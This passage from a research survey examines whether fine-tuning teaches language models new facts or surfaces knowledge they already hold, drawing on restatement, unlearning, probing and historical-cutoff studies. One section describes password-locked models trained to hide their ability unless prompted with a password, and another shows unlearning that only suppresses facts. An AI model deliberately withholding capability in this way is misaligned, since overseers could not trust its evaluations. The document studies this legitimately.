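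SPA's 0.8-point lead over EntiGraph on QuALITY is too small to show that SPA is better. When Tang and colleagues retrained a model on EntiGraph's published text, it scored 54.5% with the original program and 55.6% with their own, a bigger difference than SPA's lead. Training with SPA on QuALITY, where Tang and colleagues left out general text, also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 62.3% to 56.0%.

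### The case for uptake

The best evidence that EntiGraph taught content comes from tests with retrieval, in which a program searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval raised the base model's QuALITY score from 39.5% to 60.4%. Training without retrieval had produced 80% of that gain. With retrieval, the trained model scored 62.6%, only about 2 points more than the base model.

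Nearly all of the trained model's 16.7-point advantage disappeared when both models had the passages, as one would expect if training and retrieval supplied the same information. If training had mainly made the model better at answering this kind of question, most of the advantage should have remained. The models still had room to improve, since GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the full documents. This result counts against format learning but not against other kinds of reuse, because retrieval would also make training redundant if training had only made old facts easier to recall.

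Yang, Band and colleagues also gave the models only a document's title and author and asked for a summary. By GPT-4's count, the EntiGraph model's longer summaries included more of the main points and few extra false claims, while the model trained on raw text mostly added false claims. Summaries have no answer options, so lucky guesses and multiple-choice test habits can't explain the difference.

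### What the generator adds

GPT-4 is much stronger than the model trained on its text, so it may have added knowledge of its own. Yang, the EntiGraph paper's lead author, returns in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) to the question of whether the gain came from learning or from copying a stronger teacher.

GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the questions without the documents, less than the trained model's 56.2%, so GPT-4's memory of the documents can't be the only source of the gain. This control is limited because GPT-4 was given each document when it wrote the restatements. It could have included conclusions that the smaller model would not have reached from the same text.

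Replacing the generator is a better control. Yang reports a run in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained, wrote 334 million tokens. Scores were lower than with GPT-4's text, but they rose at the same rate and finished above 51.3%, so at least 11.8 of the 16.7 points didn't require a stronger generator. Lin, Berges and colleagues found no benefit from a stronger generator. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% on SimpleWikiQA when trained on text it had written itself and 62.3% when trained on text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

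The generator did matter in Tang and colleagues' tests on QuALITY. With 27 million tokens, SPA scored 52.3% using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 55.5% using GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the stronger model, may have added knowledge or just restated the documents better.

Another check is to compare the generated text with its sources. The EntiGraph paper did this for 150 random sentences. It judged 53% to be subjective and found that the source documents supported 94% of the rest. That is a good rate, but the corpus is so large that the unsupported sentences would still come to about 12 million tokens, nine times the length of the original documents. The check also leaves out the subjective sentences, where a generator's own interpretation is most likely to appear.

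In the SQuAD experiment, the same Qwen model wrote the texts and trained on them, so they could not have added knowledge from another model, but they could still repeat what Qwen had learned in pre-training. One source passage describes Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno in California. Although the prompt forbade background knowledge, the generated text added that Fresno is the state's fifth-largest city and has a university. Training on facts Qwen already knew could make them easier for it to recall. The generated text also described two of Sunnyside's main roads as its eastern and southern boundaries, which the passage does not support.

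A stricter control would change facts in the source documents before the generator restates them. A model that gave the changed answers must have learned them from the documents. None of these studies reports such a test.

### Documents the model may already know

The QuALITY documents include published journalism, such as a David Plotz article on American dentistry, so Llama may have trained on some of them already. Yang, Band and colleagues argue that the collection is obscure enough, because GPT-4's score rose by about 35 points when it was given the documents. This gain shows that GPT-4 could not recall much of the content, but it is weaker evidence that Llama had never learned it.

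Prior knowledge is a bigger problem for the other tests. SQuAD and SimpleWikiQA come from Wikipedia, and Lin, Berges and colleagues say that every mainstream model has seen this information several times in pre-training. An 8-billion-weight model may still have failed to store many rare facts, so the gain they report could come from learning new facts, recalling stored ones better, or both. On MultiHop-RAG, the base models already answered 61% and 73% of the questions correctly. One question describes Alameda Research by its links to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse in 2022 was worldwide news.

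The control for this is to use invented or very recent documents. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, took the second approach. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in the United States in 2024, and tested three models whose pre-training data ended earlier. The four-option questions required combining several facts. (The lead author is Zhuoyi Yang, who did not work on EntiGraph.)

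| Model | Base model | Trained on plain documents | Base model with retrieval | Trained on question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Two of the base models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which fits the claim that the events were new to them. Twenty passes through the plain documents added only 4 to 7 points, while retrieval added 38 to 43. This agrees with the poor result for raw text on QuALITY, but it isn't a full test of training on documents, because the researchers trained only small adapters in the attention layers and didn't try restating the documents. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned almost no new facts when they trained only those layers.

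### Practice that resembles the test

Training on question-answer pairs gave the highest scores, 54 to 56 points above the base models. To guard against overlap with the test, Yang, Song and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write the training questions and GPT-4 to write the test questions. But both models used the same short passages, and each wrote two questions per passage, so many of the test questions probably ask about facts that also appear in the training questions.

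Much of the gain might not depend on the facts at all, though learning a fact from one question and using it to answer another would still be uptake. The same study trained models on 90% of QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each, and tested them on the other 10%. Scores rose by 41 to 48 points, even though most of the training questions presumably didn't contain the test answers. The trained models also had a new output layer that chose directly among the options, whereas the base models had to give the most probability to the right letter. Some of the gain on the 2024 events must therefore come from format.

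To find out how much, researchers could train a copy of the model on questions about some events and test it on questions about others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran this control with fictional events, but Yang, Song and colleagues did not.

Practice that resembles the test is a smaller concern for the restatement methods, because EntiGraph prompts a model to write prose about entities, not questions. In a separate run, Yang, Band and colleagues trained on 28 million tokens of generated question-answer pairs, and the score rose much faster than it did with EntiGraph text. Practice with questions therefore helps on this test, but EntiGraph reached a similar score without it by using more text.

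One of SPA's seven prompts generates questions, so Tang and colleagues tested each prompt alone on SQuAD, with 22 million tokens each. The implications prompt scored 85.5% and the question prompt 84.7%, compared with 87.7% for all seven together. Most of the gain therefore didn't require generated questions.

Lin, Berges and colleagues compared two versions of Active Reading, one of which specified the kind of test in the generator's input. Specifying the test raised the SimpleWikiQA score by 2.9 points but lowered the score on facts from company filings by 4.7. They also checked how often the generated texts contained the answers to 100 test questions. Generated question-answer pairs covered the most answers, but training on them gave a much lower score than Active Reading. Having the answer in the training text was not enough, which fits their view that varied presentation matters.

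None of the three restatement studies trained a copy of the model on restatements of other documents and then tested it on the original questions. This control would show how much of the gain comes from practice with this style of text. The retrieval result suggests such practice accounts for little of EntiGraph's gain. But QuALITY is a four-option test like the one Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, where accuracy rose almost as much on events the model had never read about as on events it had read about.

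## New labels placed on categories the model already knows

Restating documents helps a model answer questions about facts in them, but fine-tuning can also help with subjects that the new data never mentions. Suppose a company gives invented names to its sales regions, which match the continents. A model trained on the regions of 30 countries could probably give the right region for most other countries, but only because it already knows which continent each country is in.

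Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied known categories with new labels that no model could guess. They took relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the label for Paris is "crab" and the label for Tokyo is "zebra". They trained models on some of the places and then asked about others, such as Munich.

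The experiment has four steps.

1. For each relation, a program draws one animal per answer from a list of 179 names and matches animals to answers at random.
2. It splits the subjects, here the places, into a training set and a held-out set. Each answer has at least four training subjects and one held-out subject.
3. The model trains on the animals for the training subjects, and all its weights can change. The training sentences mention neither the continents nor the rule. They give each fact in four wordings, and the model sees each wording 20 times.
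4. The model answers for the held-out subjects in a fifth wording. It is right if it gives the correct animal a higher probability than any other animal in that relation.

The sentences describe an imaginary novel in which every entry in a book has an animal emblem, for example "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". The fictional setting avoids teaching the model something false about the real Italy. The test wording uses "medallion" instead of "emblem".

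Mehri and Schütze ran this experiment on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on 70 relations, including where companies are headquartered and the size of towns. Every model labelled all its training subjects correctly in every relation, so too little training can't explain the failures on held-out subjects.

A fact is called active if the model can use it to learn something else, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. For example, the fact that Munich is in Europe is active when the model uses it to answer with the new label "crab". A fact that is inert in one task might still be active in another.

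### Reading the old category from the base model

Mehri and Schütze expected facts to be active when a very simple classifier could read them from the base model's internal state. They gave the base model the words "Paris is located in", took its state at "Paris" and compressed it to 16 numbers. A linear probe then scored each continent by multiplying these numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. The continent with the highest score was the probe's answer.

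The researchers divided the training subjects into ten groups and tested the probe on each group after fitting it to the other nine, without using the held-out subjects. They then subtracted the accuracy of always naming the most common answer from the probe's accuracy. The result measures how readable a relation is before fine-tuning.

Readability strongly predicted accuracy on held-out subjects. Within each model, the correlation across the 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, so readability accounted for roughly 76–85% of the variation in accuracy.

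Simpler properties of a relation could raise both its readability and its held-out accuracy, so the researchers controlled for four of them: how accurately the base model recalled the original answers, how many answers there were, how many subjects the model trained on, and how often the subjects appeared in a large pre-training corpus. For each model, they removed the part of each measure that these properties could predict and correlated what remained. With all four controls together, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

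Recall was a weaker predictor of held-out accuracy. Its correlation was 0.63 to 0.74 on its own and 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability. This may be because a model can work out a place's continent when a question requires it without doing so every time it reads the place's name. The sentence about the emblem doesn't require the continent, so the model may not work it out when trained on that sentence.

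Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so it could have found structure that no linear probe can read, but it mostly didn't. The probe uses only 16 fixed numbers per subject. This makes the result less circular than it may seem, even though the probe also learns from some subjects and is tested on others.

The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has treated Munich as an Asian city. Mehri and Schütze translated all 37,571 wrong answers back into the original categories and checked which explanations predicted each one, splitting the credit when several did. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its mistakes. The base model's three highest-ranked answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.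 The probe therefore has some predictive value for individual subjects as well as whole relations, but it leaves most of the mistakes unexplained.

### Seven bits of new information

Suppose the model has to label 100 places with five animals. If the places had nothing in common, each label would be a separate choice among five, and storing them all would take 100 × log₂ 5, or about 232 bits. A model that already knows each place's continent only has to learn which animal goes with which of the five continents. There are 5! = 120 ways to match them, so this takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Both figures assume that the model knows which five animals are in use, so the test compares only those five.

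The remaining 225 bits specify which places belong together, and they come from pre-training. By this count, pre-training supplies 97% of the information behind the 100 answers. But the expected scores in this idealised case show that the answers depend just as much on the 6.9 new bits.

| | No training on the labels | Training on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't know the continents | 20% | 20% |
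| Model knows the continents | 20% | Up to 100% |

To work out that Munich goes with "crab", a model must already know that Munich, like Paris, is in Europe, and must learn from the new content that "crab" is used for Europe. The gain of up to 80 points needs both reuse of the old knowledge and uptake of the new label, so, as with the made-up capitals, subtraction can't divide the gain between them.

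A model could score 100% on the training subjects either by memorising each one's label or by learning the rule, so only the held-out subjects distinguish the two. Each relation had at least 25 training subjects, and memorising 25 labels separately, with five possible labels for each subject, takes about 58 bits, compared with 6.9 bits for the rule.

### What a correct held-out answer can mean

To label Munich correctly, the model needs both knowledge from pre-training and a rule from fine-tuning. It already knew which continent Munich is in, but it could learn which label goes with that continent only in fine-tuning. A gain on held-out items like Munich therefore doesn't prove that the model only reused what it knew, or that it learned a new ability. In Gekhman and colleagues' questions, one fact can't be inferred from another, so a gain on held-out questions there must be reuse.

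The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms for what genes do, assigns each term an arbitrary number, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus". In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 400 of these codes and tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. It got only 22 of the 379 (5.8%) right at any point in 20 passes through the training data. For most of those 22, the base model had already produced the code at least once in 50 attempts. Knowing one code barely helps to predict another, so this small gain on untrained codes probably comes almost entirely from pre-training.

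Experimenters can test whether a model learns from the new data by reassigning the labels. If Europe's label becomes "zebra" and a newly trained model answers "zebra" for Munich, the answer must depend on the new data. Mehri and Schütze trained one model three times on every relation, with a new random matching each time, and the correlation with readability stayed at 0.92 or 0.93. It was also between 0.91 and 0.93 when they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts. The success therefore doesn't come from a chance association between a particular label and what it stands for, such as "crab" and Europe.

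The corresponding test for reuse would assign the animals to cities without regard to continent. Munich's label could then not be predicted from the training data, and held-out accuracy should fall to chance.

### A less artificial case

The animal-emblem task is unlikely to come up in practice, and it is easier than most real tasks in at least two ways. First, its rule has no exceptions, unlike most real regularities. For example, someone who grew up in France and writes in French is probably a native speaker of French, but may not be. Second, the test compares only the labels in use, so a model that ranks "crab" first among five animals might still write something else if it could answer freely.

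*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a more natural combination of old and new information. The experimenters gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on their distances and compass directions from other cities. To prevent easy solutions, they used only other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances. They then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there.

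The fine-tuned models consistently beat a baseline that counted how often the same answer came up for the other code names. The training data contained nothing about food, so the model must have learned about the food in pre-training. But the code name was new, and only the distances could connect it with Paris. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, so it probably made the connection during fine-tuning. This ability was unreliable on some of the paper's other tasks.

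Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the task with Gemma 3, Google's 12-billion-weight model. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a single vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state at the code name. This did at least as well as training an adapter, although adapters across all layers did very badly on this task. Since the vector was trained only on distances and directions, the model must already have had its other knowledge of the city. They hypothesize that fine-tuning moves the state towards a concept that the base model already has.

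However, the vector doesn't simply copy the state for the city's real name. It pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the real name and the code name, and repeated training runs produced vectors that barely resembled one another.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an even simpler way to attach a new label to something the model already knows. It adds a new word to the vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. One such word stood for short answers. The base model's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples averaged 90. A model can write briefly without this training, so it mainly has to learn what the new word means.

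### Does readable structure cause the gain?

Mehri and Schütze measured readability but didn't change it, so their correlation can't show that it causes success on held-out subjects. A probe shows only that a state contains some information, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that the model may not rely on it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the direction that best detects a concept with the one that best changes a model's behaviour. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accepts that linear probes work well but argues that researchers shouldn't assume models compute in such a simple way. He trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly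 he applied it.

Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often a subject appeared in pre-training, but not for how often it appeared together with its answer. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how well a linear formula could stand in for a model's own step from a subject to its answer. This correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer appeared together, but only at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared at all. Some of Mehri and Schütze's correlation could therefore reflect how often texts mention Munich and Europe together. That needn't be a rival explanation, because frequent joint mentions may be what makes the continent readable.

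Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* that measurements of linearity also change with the wording of the prompt. A relation that shows little linearity with one prompt might show more with another.

Two experiments that changed the model provide better evidence of a cause. In Allen-Zhu and Li's study of invented people, the model was first pre-trained on one biography per person. A nearly linear probe could then identify a person's employer from the model's state just before the employer's name, but at earlier points in the biography it was right only about 2% of the time. After pre-training on five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the probe was right almost every time, even before the text had given any of the person's details. Accuracy on held-out questions also rose sharply. The change in the text must have caused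 both improvements, though possibly in separate ways.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a more direct test. It compares models pre-trained from different random seeds. Only a few of these models generalised well after fine-tuning. Inserting the true map coordinates into a model's internal representation raised held-out performance almost to its maximum, but inserting shuffled coordinates did not. Training a poor model to imitate a good model's internal representation also helped, while training it to imitate the good model's behaviour did not.

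This is good evidence that the structure itself matters, at least for geography. But linear probe scores were a fairly weak guide to which of these models would succeed. The top tenth of models by probe score included only 7 of the 15 that generalised well, so a poor probe score doesn't mean fine-tuning will fail.

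## Models whose earlier knowledge is known in advance

If experimenters sort facts by the base model's answers, they can mistake a fact that the model learned but can't retrieve for one it never learned. This problem is much smaller if they know beforehand what the model has learned. They can suppress facts that a model has demonstrably learned, so that any recovery is reuse of earlier knowledge. Or they can train a model only on text from before a certain date, so that whatever it later learns about more recent events should be uptake of new content.

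### Suppressing facts and testing for them

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular facts from a model. A model that then fails questions about those facts may have lost them, or may still store them without giving them as answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. One version uses the years of major 20th-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975.

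1. The experimenters divide the facts at random into five groups of 157. Four groups make up a set called *T*, and the fifth is *V*.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, which lowers the model's accuracy on both sets.
3. They train the model on the facts in *T* again, as four-option questions.
4. They test it on *V*.

The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos became king doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. If accuracy on *V* rises, the answers can't have come from *T*, so they must already have been in the weights. Gekhman and colleagues' held-out questions follow the same logic, but here the testers also know that the model could answer before the suppression.

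Deeb and Roger define removal precisely. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, let θ be the model's weights, and let *U* be the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

which means that the weights after unlearning carry no information about *Y*. They would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, if the organisation had started a year later. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on *V* as a practical substitute for this quantity. High accuracy shows that the information is still there, while low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone.

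Training on *T* could also raise the score by teaching the model the question format. To allow for this, the experimenters give the original model the same training and compare the two:

recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after training on *T*).

They tried three unlearning methods, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts from pre-training, including the historical dates, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so the methods had mostly suppressed these facts without removing them.

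The recovery rate is somewhat inflated because guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, so the model would have just over four-fifths of the original model's margin above guessing.

### The check with random birthdays

Independence is only an assumption when the events are real. Training on *T* might teach the model something general about the questions, such as that the right year tends to lie between the wrong ones. A model that never knew any of the events would control for this, but every version of Llama 3, the main model in the study, was trained on text about the 20th century.

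Deeb and Roger therefore also made up facts by pairing random names with random birth years, such as Aidan Li with 1965. They took a model that had never seen any of these birthdays, trained it on *T* and tested it on *V*. The highest accuracy was 31.2%, and some of the excess over 25% probably comes from picking the highest of several results. Training on *T* therefore reveals very little about *V*, so a much higher score would have to come from the weights.

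The suppressed birthdays were harder to recover than the historical dates. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give if the original model scored close to 100%. The model had learned the birthdays in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. If so, how easily a model loses an invented fact may be a poor guide to how it stores facts from pre-training. However, they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts.

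This result depended on a small detail of the data. An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally contained a few names twice, with different years, and training on *T* did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the experimenters replaced them, and those two methods no longer recovered most of the information. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, since a second Aidan Li with a different birthday wouldn't reveal the first one's birthday.

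Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find facts known to still be in the weights. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until the model got 98% right. They then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have stored them. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on others that the model was supposed to keep. Training on *T* brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays back up to 83%.

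The test could still miss some stored facts if a model suppressed each one in a different part of the network, because training on some of them might not recover the rest. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because it's hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Earlier models with hidden abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built models with known abilities to study what fine-tuning does to them. They used software that turns a written procedure directly into a network's weights. One model counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using data in which the two counts could differ by a fixed amount. On such strings, the model can get the right answer by adding a constant to its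 old count, without learning to count the new letter.

Across their experiments, fine-tuning mostly added a thin layer of this kind, which they call a wrapper, on top of the old procedure. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the old ability. A good score on the new task can therefore depend on the old ability, and the score may not hold up on strings where the counts differ by some other amount.

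In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password measures the ability that fine-tuning could recover. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of that ability without the password. One solution can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of that gain must come from ability the model already had. Recovery on multiple-choice knowledge questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

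Unlike an ordinary base model, these models were trained to withhold good answers, perhaps through a mechanism that many questions share and that a little more training can switch off. A base model that fails to recall an obscure fact may have no such mechanism, only a weak memory of the fact. The high recovery rates show that fine-tuning can make many stored facts accessible at once, but they don't measure how much of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning comes from this.

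### A model trained on text from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that should lack much of modern knowledge. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Comparing the two models after the same fine-tuning shows how much difference modern pre-training makes.

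The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, models trained on pages transcribed by conventional software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the software's transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

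The corpora also differ considerably in subject matter, as the developers warn in the notes to their published code, talkie-lm. A difference between talkie and its twin may therefore come from subject matter rather than from what happened after 1930.

One early experiment tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a programming language created decades later, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, they solved far fewer problems than models trained on web text. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. Given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places, one of the models, talkie, changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift. It took the Python from the prompt but had probably learned the idea of undoing a shift in pre-training.

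### Teaching talkie 1,000 later facts

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used talkie to compare how well AI systems construct training data. Its test has 1,000 questions about facts from after talkie's cutoff, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. Half the questions are about people and half about events. The experiments started from the version of talkie that its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

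1. An AI system turns Wikipedia text into training examples, each with a supporting passage, a question and an answer.
2. A fixed copy of talkie, the teacher, reads the passage and the question, and gives a probability to each possible next word of the answer.
3. A second copy, the student, does the same without the passage. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The testers give the student new questions with several possible answers. They count the answer with the highest average log-probability per token as its choice.

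At each word of the answer, the training minimises

KL( *P*(next word | passage, question, answer so far) ‖ *Q*(next word | question, answer so far) ),

where *P* is the teacher and *Q* the student. The student never sees the passage, so it has to store the fact in its weights to match the teacher.

A second set of questions, about facts from before the cutoff, tested whether talkie kept its old knowledge. The table gives results for no training, for data that people selected with keywords and rules, and for data from two of the seven AI systems. The AI systems' scores are averages over three runs.

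| Training data | Later facts | Earlier facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| Human-designed selection | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| Built by Claude 4.7 | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| Built by Kimi-3 | 60.6% | 48.7% |

The untrained model's score of 39.1% must come from guessing, from clues in the questions (a person's name may suggest a nationality, for example) or from leaked modern text. Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of answer options, so it's unclear how far this score is above chance. The relevant result for Kimi-3 is therefore the gain of 21.5 points.

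The earlier facts are a useful control for question format. If training had mainly made talkie better at this kind of question, its score on earlier facts should have risen too, but with Kimi-3's data it rose by only 0.9 points. Most of the gain therefore looks like uptake of new content. The control isn't perfect, because talkie could have become better at the questions while forgetting some old facts, and the two effects would cancel out.

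It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning the particular facts tested. Before training, talkie would presumably give a low probability to an answer such as "television presenter" for any person. Training on other people from the same decades would make such an answer more likely. That is still new information, but a model could use it to choose the right option without learning anything about the person being asked about. Training on half of the facts and testing on the other half would measure this effect.

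Each AI system could revise its data several times in a run, and Yuan and colleagues reported the round that scored highest on the later facts, which also inflated the scores somewhat. But Kimi-3's first rounds averaged 50.7%, 11.6 points above the untrained model, so picking the best round can't explain the whole gain.

Yuan and colleagues didn't give the modern twin the same training. The twin would probably start with a higher score, because many of these facts are on the web. If the same data raised its score much less than talkie's, that would be further evidence that talkie's gain depends on facts talkie lacked.

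### The same coding practice for both twins

The twin comparison has been made for one skill, repairing software. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of an AI agent repairing software. Over five test runs, the resulting model solved an average of 20 of 446 programming tasks taken from real projects (4.48%). The same recipe applied to the modern twin produced *talkie-web-coder*, which solved an average of about 26 tasks (5.75%) over three runs. Individual runs ranged from 16 to 23 solved tasks for talkie and from 23 to 31 for the twin, so the gap of six tasks could be due to chance.

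Talkie's pre-training should have contained no Python, so its ability to repair Python programs must depend on the fine-tuning data. There is no score from before fine-tuning, but at that point the model could write only one-line programs when shown examples, so it would have solved almost none of these tasks. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a largely new skill.

The twin's small lead is weaker evidence that earlier exposure to code doesn't matter. Both scores are very low, and the twin was trained on general web pages, which contain far less code than the pre-training data of coding models.

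Comparing similar models with different cutoffs might be cleaner than comparing talkie with a model trained on the web. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, mentions one family of such models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could fine-tune a model with an early cutoff and one with a late cutoff on the same facts about the 1920s.

### Events before and after 1913

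Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To check the cutoff, they collected 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how surprising each description was to the model. Their measure is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length in bytes),

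which is the loss in different units. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events up to 1913 and 1.604 on later ones. For a description of 100 bytes, that is about 37 more bits. Talkie's average rose from 1.138 before its own cutoff to 1.605 after it.

Part of such a rise could come from the wording of the descriptions, since events of the computer age need words that no text from 1913 contains. The rise therefore needs to be compared with results from a control model, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model with a cutoff, also points out. Luo and colleagues used a modern Llama model, and its surprise was no higher for 20th-century events than for earlier ones. This shows that the later descriptions are not harder for every model, but it can't separate the effect of unfamiliar events from that of unfamiliar words.

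Luo and colleagues then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The strict standard required an answer to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
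| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Instruction tuning raised talkie's strict score on earlier events by 31.6 points and left its score on later events at zero. If the tuning had supplied a broad range of historical facts from modern sources, talkie should have been able to answer some questions about later events too. Most of the gain therefore looks like elicitation. However, the tuning data included material from old encyclopedias, which could have taught or reinforced facts about earlier events without raising the score on later ones.

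TypewriterLM provides a similar result with a smaller dataset, modelled on LIMA's. After fine-tuning on 1,030 examples, its relaxed score on earlier events more than tripled, and using 287,860 examples gave no further improvement on that measure. The answers in both datasets came from historical documents, and 1,030 examples can't have covered many of the events in the test.

### Misdated text and modern helpers

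Later information can get into a corpus with a historical cutoff if documents have wrong dates or if old books contain modern introductions or footnotes. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its developers had filtered the corpus for anachronisms.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to their largest source, which sometimes dated a periodical by the year the series began. A journal of the US House of Representatives that started in 1789 therefore passed the filter, including a volume that discusses the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A series on mineral resources that started in 1882 brought in text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

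A model can store a fact that it fails to give as an answer, so the near-zero scores on later events don't show that leaks are negligible. Some of the gain in Yuan and colleagues' test could therefore come from reusing leaked facts. The known leaks in talkie mostly concern the 1930s and 1940s, so breaking down the scores by decade would help. A similar gain on facts from the 2010s would be much harder to attribute to leaks.

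Talkie may also have learned later information from modern models. Its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and after this process an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Yuan and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of talkie and used modern models to help build their training examples. Those models could have added facts that weren't in the Wikipedia passages, so talkie's gain may not come entirely from the passages.

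Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM by restricting the words in its training answers. Each answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, which people then checked for later knowledge. For the larger set, a version of TypewriterLM trained on those thousand pairs wrote the questions.

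## Counting the bits that a training set supplies

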